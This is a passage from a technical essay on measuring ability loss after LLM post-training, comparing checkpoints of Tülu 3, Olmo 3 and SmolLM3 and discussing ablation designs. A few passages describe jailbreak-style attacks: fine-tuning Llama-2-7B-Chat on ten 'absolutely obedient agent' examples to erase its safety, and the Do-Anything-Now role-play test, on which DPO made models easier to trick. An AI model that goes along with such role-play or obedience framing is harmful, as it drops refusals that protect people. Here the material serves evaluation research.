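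Comparing models on their best prompts can bias the result. If an investigator tries 20 prompts on one model and two on the other, the first has more chances to score well by luck. The investigator should try the same number of prompts on both models and choose the best ones using questions that are not in the final test.

Prompts may matter so much because a model has to infer which task it faces before it can do it. One way to write this is

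$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $t$ the task the model takes the prompt to pose. Say that a model translates French correctly 90% of the time when it recognises a request for translation. After training on many summaries, it treats 40% of such requests as requests for a summary. Its measured accuracy falls to 54%, although it translates as well as before. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable should bring the score back.

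Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made this argument in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). According to Harmon's summary, they concluded that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about the task but leaves its capabilities in place. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite the same work as evidence that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost. If a prompt restores an ability, that is strong evidence for this explanation in that particular case, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence against it, because a better prompt may exist.

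Worked examples are the usual way to make a task clear. They helped with Harmon's code-trained models, and InstructGPT's SFT model showed no loss on DROP when it was given them. Supervised fine-tuning, at least, left the ability to answer the questions mostly intact.

However, a model can also learn a simple task from the examples themselves. It might well learn a simple sorting rule from three labelled queries, though it won't learn algebra from three solved problems. If examples restore performance on such a simple task, the investigator should check how much they help a model that never had the ability.

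### Retraining briefly

The last check is to train the weakened model a little on the old task and see how quickly the ability returns. Recovery is hard to tell from fresh learning, but Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

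Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even after all the training on new people, it got 96% right. That is a fair amount of retraining, but it couldn't have taught the model the test answers, since one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. The model must have kept the facts but stopped producing them in answer to questions. They call this spurious forgetting.

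Their experiment on safety is less convincing. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never been safe. A base model should be trained on the same ten refusals as a control. If it needs far more training to reach 99%, the chat model's quick recovery is good evidence that some of its original safety training survived.

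Palit and colleagues found that temporary and lasting losses can occur in the same run. They trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, with no old facts mixed in. Its recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Someone who tested only a single checkpoint from the middle of this run would badly overestimate the lasting damage.

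When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, old facts never came back during training, but Palit and colleagues restored most of them by removing one direction from each weight update. So an ability that fails to return may still be there. The slow decline looks more like real forgetting. These results all come from one pretrained model with a billion parameters, and the two sets of new facts differed in several ways. The balance between the two kinds of loss could therefore be quite different in a large assistant.

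In the small models that Palit and colleagues trained from scratch, the representations of old facts moved a long way together during the collapse, but the models retained the facts. This is a reason for caution about defining real forgetting by how far a model's internal representations have moved, as *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) does with a distance threshold.

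Another approach is to retrain the model without indicating which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with random rewards to train two OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on identical responses with identical rewards. Over 16 runs each, the pretraining checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points from 2.5%, and the mid-training checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points from 13.5%. They take the difference as a sign of dormant ability.

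The results varied widely between runs, though, and the second checkpoint reached 57% in its best one. Identifying that run requires knowing the correct answers, so the average is the safer figure. Mao and colleagues also studied abilities that form during pretraining, and did not test whether the method can detect an ability that post-training has hidden. Their results do show why equal scores can mislead, since two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when the rewards were for correct answers.

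### When the base model gets too little credit

The same measurement errors often lower the base model's score. Suppose the base model can answer 70 questions out of 100, but a poor prompt or a strict scorer gives it credit for only 40. After post-training, it can no longer answer 10 of those 70, but it gets credit for the other 60. Its score rises by 20 points even though it can answer fewer questions. Counting the questions that flip from right to wrong also misses some of the loss, because a question can count as forgotten only if the base model got credit for it. If the losses are spread evenly across the 70 questions, the count will include about six of the ten.

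In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported lower scores for the starting model than its developers or standardised evaluations had found. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated starting model. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to the prompt format, answer parsing, sampling temperature and token limits, among other things. But they compared published scores without rerunning the models, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too.

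Lyu avoids that problem by rescoring both models' outputs in the same way. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained by RLVR on mathematics, scoring programs copied from public code gave an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests from outside mathematics. Lyu's program, which reads answers in the text as well as in boxes, gave a gain of 4 points. By that measure, 82% of the pooled gain was a change in where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when Lyu instead used language models that read whole responses. These gains are on Lyu's own prompts, and the releases' published scores may contain less of this error. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, DAPO, showed almost none of it, so no standard correction can be applied to other people's results.

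A better prompt can remove much of the same error. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, and its score under a strict scorer rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Rewording the prompt raised the score before training to 54.4%, and a single worked example raised it to 55.5%. With either change, the gain from training shrank from 64 points to 20 or less.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, briefly trained every model on the test format before comparing them. They used reinforcement learning, first on one labelled example, then on the benchmark's own questions with each model's most common answer treated as correct. The original papers reported that the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost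 vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead.

Some of the 27 points may have come from differences between the original evaluations. Training on the benchmark's questions may also have improved the base model's ability rather than only revealing it. Wang and Heckel found nearly the same scores on questions they had held out, which makes memorisation unlikely, but the model could still have improved at mathematics in general.

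Measuring the base model's abilities more fully can reveal losses as well as gains from post-training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, compared the answer a model gives by default with what it can find in 200 attempts. On 300 mathematics questions, a model trained with DAPO scored 14.7 points higher than its base model by default. But the share of questions it could solve at least once in 200 attempts was 13.3 points lower, a loss of 40 questions that the default score alone would not have shown. Doubling the number of attempts didn't help the trained model, while the base model solved slightly more questions. A right answer in 200 attempts may sometimes be luck, and few users would sample that many.

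## Comparing released checkpoints stage by stage

If a loss survives rescoring and better prompts, the cheapest way to start looking for its cause is to score the checkpoints that the developer saved between stages. This takes no new training. For a model that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), the total change in a score $S$ splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{base}} = (S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{DPO}} - S_{\text{SFT}}) + (S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}})$$

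Suppose a base model scores 60 on a history test, then 57 after SFT, 52 after DPO and 55 after RL. It has lost 5 points overall. SFT lowered the score by 3 points, DPO lowered it by another 5, and RL raised it by 3.

Comparing released checkpoints takes much less compute than retraining, but evaluation can still require a substantial amount. Ettinger and colleagues used between 10 and 20% of their compute budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for their 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

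### What a stage difference measures

If the developer trained the DPO checkpoint directly from the SFT checkpoint, that training run caused any real difference between their scores. But the difference measures the combined effect of the run's prompts, responses, objective, learning rate and length. Separating these effects requires retraining with some of those factors changed, as Tülu 3's developers did for its SFT data.

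In an experiment on Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs with preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. DPO on these pairs raised a 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered it to 64.5. Comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO would show the gain, but not that training on the same preferred responses with a different objective lowers the average.

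A stage difference also depends on all the training that came before it. In the earlier notation, the DPO stage difference is $C(\{\text{SFT}, \text{DPO}\}) - C(\{\text{SFT}\})$, which doesn't measure the effect of DPO without SFT. The three differences would add up to the total for any four numbers, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the effects are separable.

Ettinger and colleagues also tried RL on the 7B model both after DPO and directly after SFT. RL raised the ten-benchmark average by similar amounts, 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 points directly after SFT. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, RL raised the score by 1.6 points after DPO but lowered it by 3.1 points without DPO. This 4.7-point difference could be chance, because it has a standard error of about 3 points. Each score comes from a single evaluation, and repeated GPQA evaluations of the same model have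 a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) evaluated their 8B model every 100 steps during RLVR and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The measured gains from RLVR on those two tests are therefore probably a little too high. Some of their runs scored even higher on school mathematics or IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests.

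### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. PopQA consists of questions about obscure facts, and HumanEval consists of the programming problems described earlier. Some prompts differed for the 405B model, so the scores are not strictly comparable across sizes.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
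|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

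The published results don't include scores for the base models, so we can't calculate the first of the three differences. Without it, we can't tell whether SFT erased some of what Llama 3.1 had learned in pretraining.

Most of the visible changes, good and bad, happened at the DPO stage. The safety average fell at every size. Knowledge scores mostly held steady or improved, but the 70B model lost 2.3 points on PopQA. It also lost 3.1 points on DROP, the reading-comprehension test on which InstructGPT had trouble, while the 8B model gained 1.2. A loss at one size therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of the same stage at another.

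The clearest case of a loss followed by a recovery is the 405B model's MATH score, which fell by 3.5 points at DPO and rose by 7.4 at RLVR. Comparing only the SFT and final models would show a gain of 3.9 points and hide the drop. It isn't clear that RLVR reversed the loss from DPO. At this size RLVR used only MATH's own training problems, so the model may simply have learned more mathematics. Some of the drop could also come from a change in how the model wrote its answers. Lambert and colleagues found that more tolerant answer extraction could raise MATH scores by up to 10 points. They used it here, but it may still miss some answers.

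In the main results, RLVR changed none of the 70B model's twelve scores by more than 0.7 points, although some of the individual tests in the safety average changed more. This is weak evidence that RLVR is harmless, because the training barely changed the model. Its KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint stayed well below 1 throughout, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate.

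One of the six safety tests, Do-Anything-Now, accounts for just over half of the drop in the safety average at DPO for the 8B model and about three-quarters for the 70B model. The test consists of 300 harmful requests wrapped in role-play meant to get past a model's refusals. The 8B model's score on it fell from 88.3 to 69.7 at DPO and then to 62.0 at RLVR. The 70B model's score fell from 93.7 to 69.0 and then to 67.7.

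Meanwhile, XSTest scores rose at the DPO stage, from 90.4 to 92.4 for the 8B model and from 91.1 to 94.9 for the 70B. XSTest mixes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous with 200 harmful ones, and a model scores by answering the first and refusing the second. The 8B model's gain amounts to nine prompts, which could easily be chance. DPO made the models easier to trick, but there is no sign here that it made them worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

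Lambert and colleagues also set aside tests that they didn't look at during development. Each matches a skill in the main set, but some stage effects look quite different on these tests. DPO raised the 70B model's MATH score by 8.6 points but left its score on DeepMind Mathematics, which tests similar skills, at about 50. Lambert and colleagues suspect that their development process partly overfitted to MATH. Their models tended to write in LaTeX even when DeepMind Mathematics didn't call for it, which interfered with the models' reasoning and made it harder to extract their answers.

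Coding results are less consistent still. On a hard set of 148 programming problems from BigCodeBench, the 8B model's score was equivalent to 17 solved problems after SFT, 14 after DPO and 11 after RLVR. The 70B model's score went from 18 to 34 to 32. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the later stages improve coding on the harder, unseen test even where SFT had the best score on the main one, but this is true of the 70B model and not the 8B.

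The 70B model's score on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems, rises by 2.2 points at DPO in the main results but falls by 0.9 in the comparison with the unseen tests. The evaluation settings presumably differed, so it is only safe to subtract scores from the same table.

### Olmo 3

Two lines of Olmo 3 models, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RL. The Think models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL, so it has no stages to compare. The scores are again for SFT, DPO and RL. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's chat responses to those of a fixed baseline model.

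| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
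| AlpacaEval | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

PopQA scores show the most regular pattern. In all four models, they rose by 4 to 5 points at the DPO stage and fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points at the RL stage. Repeated evaluations of the same model differ by only about 0.2 points on this test, so noise in the answers can't explain these changes. The four models share much of their data, so they aren't independent evidence, but the pattern is still more convincing than a drop in only one model.

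The PopQA scores may have changed without the models gaining or losing knowledge. The scorer gives credit if the expected answer appears in the response, so a model that names several candidates could score higher without knowing more. Longer responses after DPO and more decisive ones after RL might explain the whole pattern. Reading a few dozen of the answers that changed would be a good way to test this.

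Both Think models got worse at following precise instructions during DPO, but RL more than made up for it. The RL data included about 30,000 prompts with precise constraints, some of them from IFEval's list, so RL trained the skill directly. The models also improved on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. They lost about 2 points there during DPO and then gained 13 during RL.

On AlpacaEval, RL reversed part of DPO's gain in three of the four models. The size of that loss depends on when the developers stop RL, and for the 32B Think model it varies a lot. Ettinger and colleagues released that model after 750 steps of RL, then continued training to 2,300 steps. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, which was its score after SFT. Over the same steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the RL data had no safety category. (Some general chat prompts came from Tülu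 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples.)

The biggest drop is between the Think and Instruct lines. At 7B, the Think SFT checkpoint scores 94.4 on MATH, and the Instruct SFT checkpoint trained from it scores 65.1. On the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the score falls from 57.6 to 7.2. The drop is mostly deliberate, because the developers wanted a model that answers without reasoning at length. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct models from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of directly from the base model, which improved the Instruct model by an average of 3.3 points in an earlier version. Because of this starting point, subtracting a base score from an Instruct SFT score measures the combined effect of two SFT stages.

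Ettinger and colleagues do publish scores for the base models, but with different tests and prompts, so the first difference is missing here too. The base scores still show losses that happened before post-training. After mid-training, the developers trained the models on long documents to extend their context, the amount of text they can take in at once. The average mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 at 7B and from 69.7 to 61.4 at 32B. Anyone who used the mid-trained checkpoint as the starting point could easily blame SFT for this loss.

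### A loss that developers noticed late

Conversely, training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on reasoning hurt its ability to use long texts. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers first extended the model's context to 64,000 tokens, then mid-trained it on 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, passing over the data four times. They followed this with SFT and anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO.

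Evaluations after preference training showed gains in mathematics, science, coding and chat, but a drop on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a fact buried in a long text. The developers traced the drop to reasoning mid-training, two stages before preference training. They would have missed this cause if they had scored only the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints.

Hugging Face gives a second possible reason, that the preference data contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens. It doesn't publish RULER scores for each stage, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also doesn't establish which aspect of the mid-training did the damage. The cause might have been the reasoning content, a shortage of long examples, or the amount of training, about 140 billion tokens in total.

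The developers repaired the loss by merging, which means averaging the weights of two models. They first averaged several preference-trained checkpoints into one, then combined it with a mid-training checkpoint that still handled long texts well:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{preference}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{mid}}$$

Merging restored the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The loss could therefore be reversed with little downside, but the success of merging doesn't identify the cause, just as the success of InstructGPT's pretraining mix didn't. Merging may also work less well elsewhere, since Harmon found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting in three other models.

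### Nearly 30 pairs of models

Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 are only three recipes. Harmon compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after some kind of further training, on 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects. The table shows the general pattern, with both forgetting and gains corrected for lucky guesses.

| Training | Examples | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate | Low |
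| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Light reasoning training from an instruct model | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| Heavy reasoning training from an instruct model | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Varied | Varied |

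Many of these developers were trying to improve mathematics and logic, and few were trying to teach a model about culture. The losses therefore tend to be in subjects that developers weren't trying to improve and that fewer of them would probably check. Forgetting was generally mild, and larger models generally forgot less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception, with losses in many subjects, but its answers often ignored the prompt and sometimes contained random text in several languages.

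Harmon found that no single factor, such as the starting model, the amount of data or the model's size, explained the results of heavy reasoning training. The OpenThinker models, which learned from a broad mix of data, forgot a low to moderate amount, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, which learned from code, forgot a lot. Intellect-2, trained by RL, hardly changed. Narrow data could plausibly explain the heavier forgetting, but these models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

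The survey provides better evidence of what usually happens than of why. Harmon groups SFT and RL together for reasoning models because their results looked similar, so the survey can't separate their effects. The base models' prompts also included worked examples that showed the answer format, while the trained models' prompts contained only instructions. This difference probably exaggerates some of the forgetting.

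Even so, the losses are much milder than those in many earlier studies. Harmon's review of that work includes *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, where Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models continually and found a drop of about 10% on MMLU that was worse for larger models. Several other studies in the review also found severe forgetting from fine-tuning a model on one task after another. The metric doesn't explain the difference, because before the correction for guessing, the share of questions that go from right to wrong is always at least as large as the net fall in accuracy. Harmon's count should, if anything, show more forgetting.

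Harmon concludes that the experiments in this literature train models differently from the way developers do. That seems right, and the mix of data is an obvious difference. The experiments train a model only on a series of narrow tasks, whereas Tülu 3's SFT data covered mathematics, code, safety, conversation and many languages at once.

Another, less reassuring explanation is that developers choose which checkpoints to release. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data for each Olmo 3 model and kept the checkpoints that did best on their tests. A run that badly damaged the model would not have been released, so Harmon's survey could not have included it. The survey fairly represents the models people use, but it may understate how much damage the same stages can do when a developer gets the settings wrong.

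### Different outcomes, different culprits

Which stage appears to cause the loss also depends on what the investigator measures. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and from each of the three Tülu 3 checkpoints made from it, then tested how often each reward model scored the better of two responses higher. The last two rows of the table show Lambert and colleagues' scores for the same Tülu 3 checkpoints answering questions themselves. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

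| Outcome | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging responses: reasoning | 79.1 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
| Judging responses: safety | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| Judging responses: overall | 72.9 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Answering: GSM8K | – | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Answering: HumanEval | – | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

When the model was used as the starting point for a reward model, its score on judging reasoning rose 6.7 points after SFT, fell 5.7 points after DPO, and ended slightly below the base model's after RLVR. Its score on solving mathematics problems rose by more than 11 points over the DPO and RLVR stages. A developer building a mathematics assistant would therefore keep both stages, while one training a reward model would start from the SFT checkpoint.

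Ahrabian and colleagues were surprised that RLVR, which trains mathematics, made models worse at judging reasoning. They note that only 31% of the reasoning pairs are about mathematics and the rest are about code. That fits the HumanEval scores, which also fell at DPO, but it doesn't explain the further drop at RLVR.

These results are less direct than benchmark scores because Ahrabian and colleagues retrained every checkpoint before testing it. They searched for the best learning rate for each one, which makes the comparison fairer, but a low score could still mean either that the checkpoint had lost the ability to judge reasoning or that it had become harder to retrain. Post-training also doesn't always cause this loss. Reward models built from Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7 on reasoning, nearly as high as those from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, while those from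 Hermes 3, which went through SFT and DPO, scored only 74.0.

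## Retraining with components removed or added

Comparing checkpoints can trace a performance loss to a training run, but finding out which part of the run caused it takes an ablation, which means changing one component and training again. Different ablation designs can give quite different estimates of the performance loss caused by the same component.

### Leave-one-out, add-one-in and factorial designs

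Suppose a developer is considering two additions to a basic recipe, a batch of safety examples and a round of preference training. The developer trains all four combinations and gets these accuracies on a test of 1,000 questions:

| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 60 | 59 |
| Safety data | 58 | 54 |

The full recipe has an accuracy of 54, 6 points below the basic one. A leave-one-out design starts from the full recipe and removes one component at a time. Removing the safety data raises accuracy to 59, and removing preference training raises it to 58. The losses attributed to these components are therefore 5 and 4 points, which add up to more than the 6 points lost.

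An add-one-in design starts from the basic recipe. Safety data alone lowers accuracy by 2 points and preference training alone lowers it by 1, so this design accounts for only half of the loss.

Both sets of numbers are right, because the safety data costs 2 points without preference training and 5 points with it. A full factorial design trains every combination and so measures this dependence directly. The interaction is

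$$54 - 58 - 59 + 60 = -3$$

If the two effects were additive, the full recipe would have scored 57.

| Design | Question it answers | Runs for $k$ components | Runs for seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What would the finished recipe regain without this component? | $k+1$ | 8 |
| Add-one-in | What does this component do to the basic recipe by itself? | $k+1$ | 8 |
| Full factorial | Does its effect depend on the other components? | $2^k$ | 128 |

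Lambert and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours for one SFT run of their 8B model and 3,200 for one of their 70B model. At 70B, training all 128 combinations of seven components would therefore take about 400,000 GPU-hours, and repeating each recipe with several seeds would multiply that total. This is why published ablations mostly use leave-one-out or add-one-in designs.

Leave-one-out can also miss a performance loss completely. If either of two overlapping safety datasets is enough to teach the model to refuse questions about household bleach, dropping just one changes nothing. Leave-one-out then attributes no loss to either dataset, although dropping both would fix the problem. Add-one-in would detect the effect of each.

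### Dividing up the interaction

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide the total performance loss among the components. They average the loss from adding a component over every order in which a developer could add the components. If the developer adds the safety data first, it lowers the score by 2 points and preference training then lowers it by 4. If preference training comes first, it lowers the score by 1 point and the safety data then lowers it by 5. The average loss is 3.5 points for the safety data and 2.5 for preference training, which add up to the total of 6.

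For a set $N$ of $k$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[C(S \cup \{i\}) - C(S)\big]$$

where $C(S)$ is again the cost of a recipe with components $S$. Calculating it exactly requires all $2^k$ recipes, though an investigator can estimate it from a random sample of orders.

Like the differences between stages, these costs add up to the total whatever the scores are, so their sum is no evidence that the causes are separable. Another recipe might score 60 with neither component, 56.5 with safety data alone, 57.5 with preference training alone, and 54 with both. Its Shapley values are also 3.5 and 2.5, but its effects are additive, so dropping the safety data recovers 3.5 points with or without preference training. In the original example, dropping the safety data recovers either 5 points or 2, depending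 on whether preference training is used. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should also publish the scores behind them.

If the four scores in the original example come from independent sets of 1,000 questions, the interaction's standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.58 \times 0.42 + 0.59 \times 0.41 + 0.54 \times 0.46}{1000}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

An interaction of −3 is then indistinguishable from zero. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 8,500 questions per recipe. Using the same questions for all four models would help, but differences between training runs would add more noise.

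Averaging also makes the cost estimates less noisy. From the same four scores, the averaged cost of 3.5 points for safety data has a standard error of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the leave-one-out cost of 5, because the average uses all four runs instead of two. So a factorial design can be worth running even for someone who doesn't care about the interaction.

### Making the comparison fair

Removing a component usually changes something else as well. If a developer takes 100,000 safety examples out of a million, training becomes 10% shorter, and the measured effect includes the effect of shorter training. Replacing those examples with more of the remaining data, such as mathematics problems, keeps the length the same, but the extra problems might themselves raise mathematics scores. If an investigator can run both versions and the results agree, that is good evidence that the safety examples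 themselves caused the loss in performance.

The choice of learning rate can reverse a result. Lambert and colleagues tried two mixes of preference data on a 70B model, and got these averages over their tests:

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The earlier mix is better by 1.6 points at the higher rate, and the final mix is better by 3.2 points at the lower one. These look like single runs, so part of the reversal may be chance. Holding the rate fixed shows how a change of data affects the existing recipe. Developers usually want to know how good the recipe could be after the change, which requires retuning the rate and giving both versions the same number of tries.

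The same developers compared preference objectives less evenly. Starting from an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7, they tried one setting of ordinary DPO, two of PPO, two of SimPO (a relative of DPO) and six of a DPO variant that adjusts for response length. Only the variant beat the checkpoint, and its settings scored from 46.8 to 57.3. This was a sensible way to find a good recipe, but it is weak evidence that ordinary DPO, which scored 55.2, does any harm, because a few more tries might well have found a setting that didn't.

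When investigators compare how much different recipes harm other abilities, it is usually better to stop each run at the same target performance than after the same number of steps. Suppose that after 1,000 steps, one recipe has raised a safety score to 90 and lost 3 points in mathematics, while another has reached only 80 and lost 2. By the time the second recipe also reaches 90, it may have lost 4 points, more than the first.

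Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Olmo 3 Think model by RL in two separate runs, one on instruction-following prompts alone and one on a mix of domains. They plotted each run's AlpacaEval score against its IFEval score. At similar IFEval scores, the model trained on the mix kept a high AlpacaEval score and the other did not, so the difference can't be due to one model learning more instruction following. But the mix also rewarded good chat responses directly, so it may have repaired damage instead of preventing it.

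Many investigators save money by running their ablations on a small model. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) offers some support for this practice in pretraining. Adding smaller models' results raised the share of variance it could predict in larger models' results from 66% to 95% on GitHub text and from 92% to 94% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But predicting loss on a type of text is easier than predicting a side effect. In Tülu 3, the DPO stage lowered the 70B model's DROP score but raised the 8B model's, so an ablation at 8B would have had no decline to explain.

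Another common stand-in is LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. This limits how training can change the model, so it could understate the damage from training all the weights. An investigator should first check that the LoRA version shows the loss at all.

### Removing data from Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues ran a leave-one-out study of Tülu 3's SFT data on an 8B model. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots. The persona data contains synthetic math, coding and instruction-following prompts, each written from the point of view of an invented person. The average covers twelve tests, including some not shown.

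| SFT data | Average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

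Removing the safety data raised GSM8K by 0.7 points and MATH by 1.1, but the average of the eleven tests other than safety fell by about 0.6. There is therefore no sign of an overall alignment tax from the safety examples in this mix. Removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2.1 points, but WildChat also accounted for a large part of the model's AlpacaEval score.

The persona data mostly did what its designers intended. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K fell without it, but their table shows a small rise. Removing it lowered IFEval by 19.2 points, yet the score on a test with unfamiliar constraints went from 17.6 to 18.0. The data apparently taught the model IFEval's list of constraints and little about following instructions in general. The mathematics data did generalize, as removing it lowered scores by 8 points on MATH and 9 on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics.

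Some of these effects could come from the amount of data. The persona sets contain about 285,000 examples, more than a quarter of the mix, and the developers don't describe replacing them with other data. Removing them raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 46.8 to 48.9. In a separate experiment, TruthfulQA scores fell as the developers used more of the full mix, so the smaller amount of data alone may explain the gain.

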